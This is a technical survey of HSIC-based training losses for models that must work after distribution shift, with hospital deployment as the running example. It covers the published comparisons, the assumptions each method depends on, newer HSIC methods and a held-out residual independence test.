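Yu, Alesiani and colleagues (2021) compared the HSIC-loss with their own losses in *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and tested it on images rotated by up to 20 degrees. For the HSIC-loss, they kept Greenfeld and Shalit's settings. One of their own losses measures the mutual information between inputs and residuals, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Another measures only the entropy of the residuals, roughly how spread out and unpredictable they are.

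| Loss | Upright images | Rotated images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.90% | 73.73% |
| Residual entropy | 91.10% | 75.48% |
| HSIC | 91.03% | 76.56% |
| Mutual information | 91.17% | 76.79% |

The HSIC-loss beat cross-entropy by 2.8 points on rotated images and by only 0.1 on upright ones, so this time almost all of the gain appeared after the shift. Because Yu and colleagues had no stake in HSIC doing well, this is the closest thing to an independent replication of the digit result. Both results concern images outside the source's range.

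The reliability of the figures is hard to judge because the paper's table gives a spread for each accuracy with no explanation of what it measures. If the spreads are in percentage points, the smallest on upright images, 0.002, is a fifth of one image in a test set of 10,000, which is hardly believable for separately trained networks. If they are fractions, the spreads on rotated images run from 3.4 to 8.6 points, more than any gap between the losses. In either case, mutual information's lead of 0.23 points over HSIC is too small to rely on.

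The HSIC-loss did worse in their second test. They trained a neural network on three seasons of the bike data, tested it on the fourth, and added artificial noise to the labels. Over ten runs, they found that the HSIC-loss was not robust to Laplace noise, and that under heavy Gaussian noise only their own two losses beat squared error. In the 2020 test, by contrast, the HSIC-loss handled Laplace noise as well as absolute error did. That test used a linear model and a truly linear relation, while here the true relation is unknown and the model is a network with three hidden layers. The robustness seen in the simple case evidently doesn't extend to every other case.

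### Why small dependence means low residual entropy

Residual entropy did fairly well on the rotated clothes, with about 60% of the HSIC-loss's gain over cross-entropy, even though its formula never looks at the inputs. Yu and colleagues give a short proof that explains why this is possible. Write I for mutual information and H for entropy (not the centring matrix). Then, for the residual R,

I(X; R) = H(R) − H(R | X)
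= H(R) − H(Y − h(X) | X)
= H(R) − H(Y | X).

The first line is the definition of mutual information. The last step holds because h(X) is constant once X is known, and subtracting a constant from Y does not change its entropy. H(Y | X) depends on the data, not the model, so the model with the lowest mutual information between residuals and inputs also has the lowest residual entropy.

Signal processing engineers have long trained models by minimising the entropy of the error, because this works well under non-Gaussian noise. For a given mean square, the Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy. Minimising squared error therefore lowers only an upper bound on the entropy of the residuals, and only Gaussian residuals reach that bound. This fits the first experiment, where squared error was hard to beat under Gaussian noise and did worse under other kinds.

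The link to that experiment may be even closer, because with the stated kernel width the HSIC-loss would only have favoured residuals that lie close together. Yu and colleagues define residual entropy as minus the logarithm of the average squared similarity between residuals. Squaring a Gaussian kernel only makes it narrower, so their loss also favours only residuals that lie close together. If the width was as stated, Greenfeld and Shalit's first test was in effect a test of minimum error entropy, and its good results under different kinds of noise are what one would expect from that method.

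The proof does not apply to HSIC in general, or even exactly to the losses that Yu and colleagues tested. Ordinary entropy does not depend on how far apart the residuals are. In the earlier four-point example, the model that always predicts 1 and the model x/2 both have a residual entropy of exactly 1 bit, although HSIC is much lower for x/2. With the kernel exp(−d²), the kernel version of entropy does fall, from 0.82 bits for the constant model to 0.32 bits for x/2, but the identity above does not hold exactly for it. The residual-entropy and mutual-information losses can therefore give different models, as they apparently did on the rotated clothes.

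The identity fails for classifiers. With two classes, a residual of −0.3 can only come from a prediction of 0.3 with label 0, and a residual of 0.7 from a prediction of 0.3 with label 1. The residual always determines the prediction, so if predictions vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite for every such model and cannot be used to rank them. The equivalence is a result about regression and only motivates the method's use in image classification.

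### Later comparisons

Later tests of the HSIC-loss are scarce. Several searches found only one newer result on the mouse-cell images, in *CytoImageNet* (Hua, Lu and Moses, 2021). *CytoImageNet* used features from two networks, one trained on everyday photographs and the other on other microscopy images, and classified each cell by its nearest neighbours among the training cells. Accuracy was 79.0% on Test3 and 87.5% on Test4, well below that of the networks trained on the cells themselves. The paper did not compare this method with the HSIC-loss.

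A search found no comparisons from 2025 or 2026 that include the HSIC-loss. Researchers still use HSIC in training. *RI-Loss* (2025) uses it to build a loss for time-series forecasting and cites Greenfeld and Shalit. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) applies it to a network's internal representations instead of its residuals.

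## When the method suits a deployed system

On a Technion project page, Shalit describes the goal as training a model on data from one hospital so that it succeeds at hospitals absent from the training data. Shalit's talk *Causal Inference and Machine Learning* covered both robust classifiers and work on choosing treatments for individual patients in an acute hospital. The 2020 experiments included no patient data, so the case for using the HSIC-loss in a hospital depends on whether its assumptions hold there. It assumes that the noise does not depend on the input, that class labels are nearly certain given the input, and that the relation between input and label stays the same at the new hospital.

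### Noise that depends on the input

The noise assumption easily fails when the outcome is length of stay. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a minor procedure (X = 0) and always stay exactly as long as expected. The other half have a major operation (X = 1). Nine in ten of them leave one day earlier than that group's average, and one in ten has complications and stays nine days longer than the average. The noise averages zero in both groups, but it is always 0 in the first and either −1 or 9 in the second.

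Least squares predicts both averages correctly. HSIC compares the whole distribution of residuals in the two groups. With the kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance in days, residuals one day apart have a similarity of 0.37 and those nine days apart have almost none. HSIC is lowest when the common outcomes in both groups have the same residual, which means shifting one group's predictions by a day relative to the other's. HSIC is then 0.0016, compared with 0.092 for the least-squares model.

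Restoring the constant splits that day between the groups, so predictions are half a day too long for the minor procedure and half a day too short for the major operation. These errors cancel on average at the source hospital. At a hospital where 90% of patients have the major operation, the average prediction is 0.4 days too short, while least squares is still right.

The skew causes the error here. If the noise in both groups is symmetric with a single peak and differs only in spread, minimising HSIC lines up the centres and gets both averages right.

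One could also model the size of the noise. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2023), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, study the relation Y = f(X) + g(X)N, where the noise N is independent of X and the positive function g scales N. One then tests whether the scaled residual, (Y − f(X))/g(X), is independent of X. Like Mooij and colleagues, they want to tell cause from effect. In one synthetic example, they clearly identified the right direction with their model, while a model with additive noise slightly favoured the wrong one.

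Scaling would not fix the problem in the length-of-stay example, because it changes the spread of the noise but not its shape. It also cannot make a model's errors equally large everywhere, because even with a perfect f, the average error is higher at a hospital with more patients for whom g is large.

### Uncertain labels

Classification faces a more basic obstacle. When labels of 0 and 1 are uncertain, the residuals can be independent of the inputs only if the model gives every input the same score h(x). The probability of a 1 must then also be the same for every input, because it is the probability of the higher residual, 1 − h(x). Independence is therefore possible only if the inputs carry no information about the label.

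If the label is certain given the input, a perfect classifier has a residual of 0 everywhere and the problem disappears. The labels of the cell images are nearly certain, because the experimenters knew which protein they had stained. In many clinical predictions, the outcome is uncertain even given the input. A patient with a 30% risk of dying within a month will either die or survive, so no classifier can reduce the residual to 0 for all such patients.

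Minimising HSIC distorts the predicted risks. Suppose two equally common groups of patients have true risks of 10% and 90%. With the kernel exp(−d²) and the constant restored, the predictions with the lowest HSIC are 4.5% and 95.5%. If the true risks are 10% and 40%, the predictions are 12.3% and 37.7%. The method exaggerates the difference between the groups in the first case and understates it in the second, whereas minimising cross-entropy or squared error recovers the true risks in both. The ranking of the groups stays the same and accuracy may not suffer, but a doctor who reads the scores as risks would be misled.

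### Hidden common causes

The third assumption often fails because something unrecorded affects both the input and the label. Suppose doctors give higher doses (X) to sicker patients, who also have worse outcomes (Y), and nobody records the severity of the illness. The relation between dose and outcome will be different at a hospital that sets doses by a fixed protocol. A model that captured the true effect of the dose would still have residuals that depend on the dose, because they include the effect of severity. Training with the HSIC-loss would move the model away from the true effect to remove that dependence.

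Saengkyongam and colleagues get around this by making the residuals independent of an instrument Z instead of the inputs. They assume that

X = g(Z, U, noise) and Y = f(X) + u(U, noise),

where U is the hidden cause and is independent of Z. For the true f, the residual contains only U and noise, so it is independent of Z. Their method, HSIC-X, looks for an f with this property.

Classical instrumental-variable methods use only the average of the residual, which is sometimes not enough to identify the effect. In one example, X = ZU + noise and Y = X + U + noise. The instrument Z changes the spread of X but not its mean, so a wrong multiple of X still leaves residuals that average zero at every value of Z. The spread of those residuals varies with Z, and HSIC can detect that. On survey data from 3,010 young men, with growing up near a college as the instrument, HSIC-X estimated that a year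 of education raises the logarithm of wages by 0.160, with a 95% confidence region from 0.097 to 0.208. The classical estimate was 0.142, with a wider interval from 0.050 to 0.273.

The true effect is not always the best predictor, because a hidden cause that is unaffected by the shift can still help to predict the label. The penalised version, HSIC-X-pen, therefore minimises

HSIC(residuals, Z) + λ · (sum of prediction losses).

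Saengkyongam and colleagues choose the largest λ for which a test does not reject independence between the residuals and the instrument. They start from the least-squares solution and use random restarts only if the residuals fail the test.

Their invariance theorem shows that if a predictor's residuals are exactly independent of Z, its expected loss stays the same under every change in the distribution of Z that introduces no new values. Such a change doesn't alter the distribution of residuals at each value of Z, and independence makes that distribution the same at every value. A second theorem shows that the best predictor with independent residuals also has the lowest worst-case loss, provided that the possible shifts include one that removes the hidden confounding without changing the range of the inputs. In simulations, HSIC-X-pen predicted much better than least squares under strong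 shifts and better than the true causal function under mild ones.

The theorem does not cover new values of Z, so if Z is the hospital's identity, it does not apply to an unseen hospital. Hospital identity is also a doubtful instrument, because quality of care differs between hospitals and affects outcomes directly. The distance from a patient's home to the hospital might serve better, if it affects only the treatment and the new hospital's patients live within the range of distances seen in training.

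HSIC-X also requires the hidden cause and the noise to affect the label additively. In *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method*, Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement by modelling the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment.

### Calibration at several hospitals

Greenfeld and Shalit returned to the hospital problem in 2021, with Yoav Wald and Amir Feder. This time they assumed labelled data from several hospitals and looked for a classifier calibrated at each one. A classifier is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness, 90% are ill. If the true figure is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier probably relies on something whose link to the illness varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians leave on X-rays.

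The four proved that, for linear classifiers and Gaussian features, calibration at enough hospitals forces the weight on every such unstable feature to zero. This takes more than twice as many hospitals as unstable features, so ten such features would need at least 21 hospitals. The hospitals must also differ in sufficiently varied ways.

In practice they add a penalty called CLOvE to the ordinary loss. For each pair of examples from the same hospital, it multiplies together the two errors in confidence and the kernel similarity between the two confidences. The total is high when the classifier is too sure, or not sure enough, at a particular level of confidence. They tested it on microscope images of tissue, some of which contained tumours. With CLOvE, average accuracy over four runs at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8% for standard training, and from 72.4% to 80.0% for DeepCORAL,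 which aligns a network's features across hospitals. The size of the first gain is uncertain because the standard training runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points before CLOvE and 4.9 after.

Calibration handles both of the difficulties that noise causes for the HSIC-loss. It requires the errors to average zero among patients with the same score, but the spread of those errors can differ between scores. Predicted risks of 10% and 90% are calibrated if those are the true risks. Unlike the HSIC-loss, calibration needs labels from several hospitals. Wald, Feder, Greenfeld and Shalit regard their theorems "more as a motivation rather than a full justification", because the theorems cover only linear models and unlimited data.

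### When a model fits its training data perfectly

Large networks can fit every training example, and this can defeat penalties meant to make them robust. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022), which Shalit co-wrote, proves this for linear classifiers trained on data from two hospitals, with more input dimensions than training examples. The data has one feature whose link to the label is the same everywhere and a second, spurious feature whose link varies.

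They show that in some problems of this kind, any method that fits all the training labels with a margin has a 99% probability of doing no better than a coin flip at the worst possible hospital. A method that does not require a perfect fit can bring the error there close to zero. In these problems, some classifier does fit perfectly while ignoring the spurious feature, but no method can reliably find it from the data. With so many dimensions, the useful part of a classifier is a weighted sum of the training examples. Fitting them all with a margin forces so much weight onto one hospital's examples that the classifier also relies on that hospital's spurious feature.

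Their two-stage remedy first fits a separate classifier for each hospital on half of that hospital's data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers, subject to a constraint that the result behave alike at both hospitals. The constraint works because the second stage has only two numbers to fit. On images of birds against land or water backgrounds, a penalty on the difference in error rates between backgrounds stopped working once an ordinary model had about 1,000 features and could fit the training data perfectly. With a version of the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

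The theorem applies whatever the loss, so changing to the HSIC-loss does not get around it in these problems. The HSIC-loss also can no longer improve a network that matches every training label exactly, because all the training residuals are then 0 and so is the estimated HSIC, however badly the network does on new inputs. Greenfeld and Shalit used early stopping and a penalty on large weights, both of which make a perfect fit less likely.

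### HSIC methods from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer methods apply HSIC to a network's internal features. *H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025) splits these features into a part the classifier uses and a part it ignores. It penalizes dependence between the used part and the input, and between the ignored part and the label. The first penalty has to stay moderate, because features fully independent of the input would be useless.

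In one test, models had to identify the left digit in images of two digits side by side. When an attacker altered the right digit to cause as many mistakes as possible, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 31.8% with cross-entropy training, but only from 97.1% to 87.5% with H-SPLID.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* deals with data in which an experimenter has set one variable, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. The method, RepLIn, makes the features for that variable independent of the features for its causes, but only on the experimental examples. The user has to know which variable causes which. In an artificial dataset where 1% of the training examples were experimental, RepLIn's accuracy on experimental test data was 78.4%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary training that sampled the experimental examples more often.

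Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to remove that requirement. They start from a hospital example in which different measurements call for different kinds of independence:

- For symptoms, which the disease causes, the features should be independent of the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis.
- For biomarkers that share a genetic cause with the disease, the diagnosis should be independent of the hospital among patients with the same features.
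- For vital signs, which also respond to unrecorded severity, the features should simply be independent of the hospital.

Their method, SaCRL, uses HSIC to measure violations of all three conditions and gives more weight to the one it can satisfy on the data without losing predictive power. They report the best accuracy so far on three standard image benchmarks for unseen settings. Wald, Feder, Greenfeld and Shalit pursued the biomarker condition through calibration. The first two conditions hold a variable fixed, so SaCRL regresses it out and applies HSIC to the residuals. The proof that this works again assumes additive independent noise.

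*RI-Loss* does use the residuals of the predictions, but it rewards dependence instead of penalizing it. It favors forecasting models whose residuals depend on a series of random noise, on the theory that a good model leaves only noise behind. The paper reports better forecasts on eight datasets. It is unclear why, because the random series is generated separately from the data and has no connection with the noise in the data.

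### Testing the residuals

Anyone deploying a regression model can check its residuals directly. The steps are:

1. Compute the residuals on source data that played no part in training.
2. Compute the HSIC between these residuals and the inputs.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the inputs, say 999 times, and compute HSIC each time.
4. Reject independence if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles give an HSIC as high as the original.

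The data must be held out because a network that has memorised its training labels has training residuals near zero. As in training, the kernel's width matters, and the median distance between examples is a safer choice than a fixed narrow width.

A failed test does not always mean that the predictions are wrong. Suppose the length-of-stay example has 100 held-out patients, 50 in each group, and five of them have long stays. The model that has both averages right fails decisively, because its residuals are 0 in one group and mostly −1 in the other. The model that is wrong by half a day in each group has the same residual for every patient except the five with long stays. All five fall in the same group in 5.6% of shuffles, so this model narrowly passes.

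It therefore helps to look at the average residual in each group too. If these averages are all close to zero, the predictions are right on average and only the noise differs. For classifiers with uncertain labels, even perfect predictions of risk will fail the independence test given enough data, so calibration within each group and each hospital is the better check. Wald, Feder, Greenfeld and Shalit found that this kind of check can predict performance after a shift. Across 300 models trained on coloured digits, calibration error in the training settings correlated at −0.92 with accuracy in a new setting where the colours were misleading.

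Passing a test on held-out data gives weak evidence about groups that are rare in that data, and none about kinds of patients the source hospital never treats.

The most serious gap concerns the covariate-shift assumption. Ulichney and Coston noted that nobody can test it directly without labels from the new hospital. Suppose smoking affects an outcome but is not recorded, and is unrelated to every recorded variable at the source hospital. The residuals can then pass the independence test with any amount of data, but at a hospital with twice as many smokers, the predictions will be off for every kind of patient.
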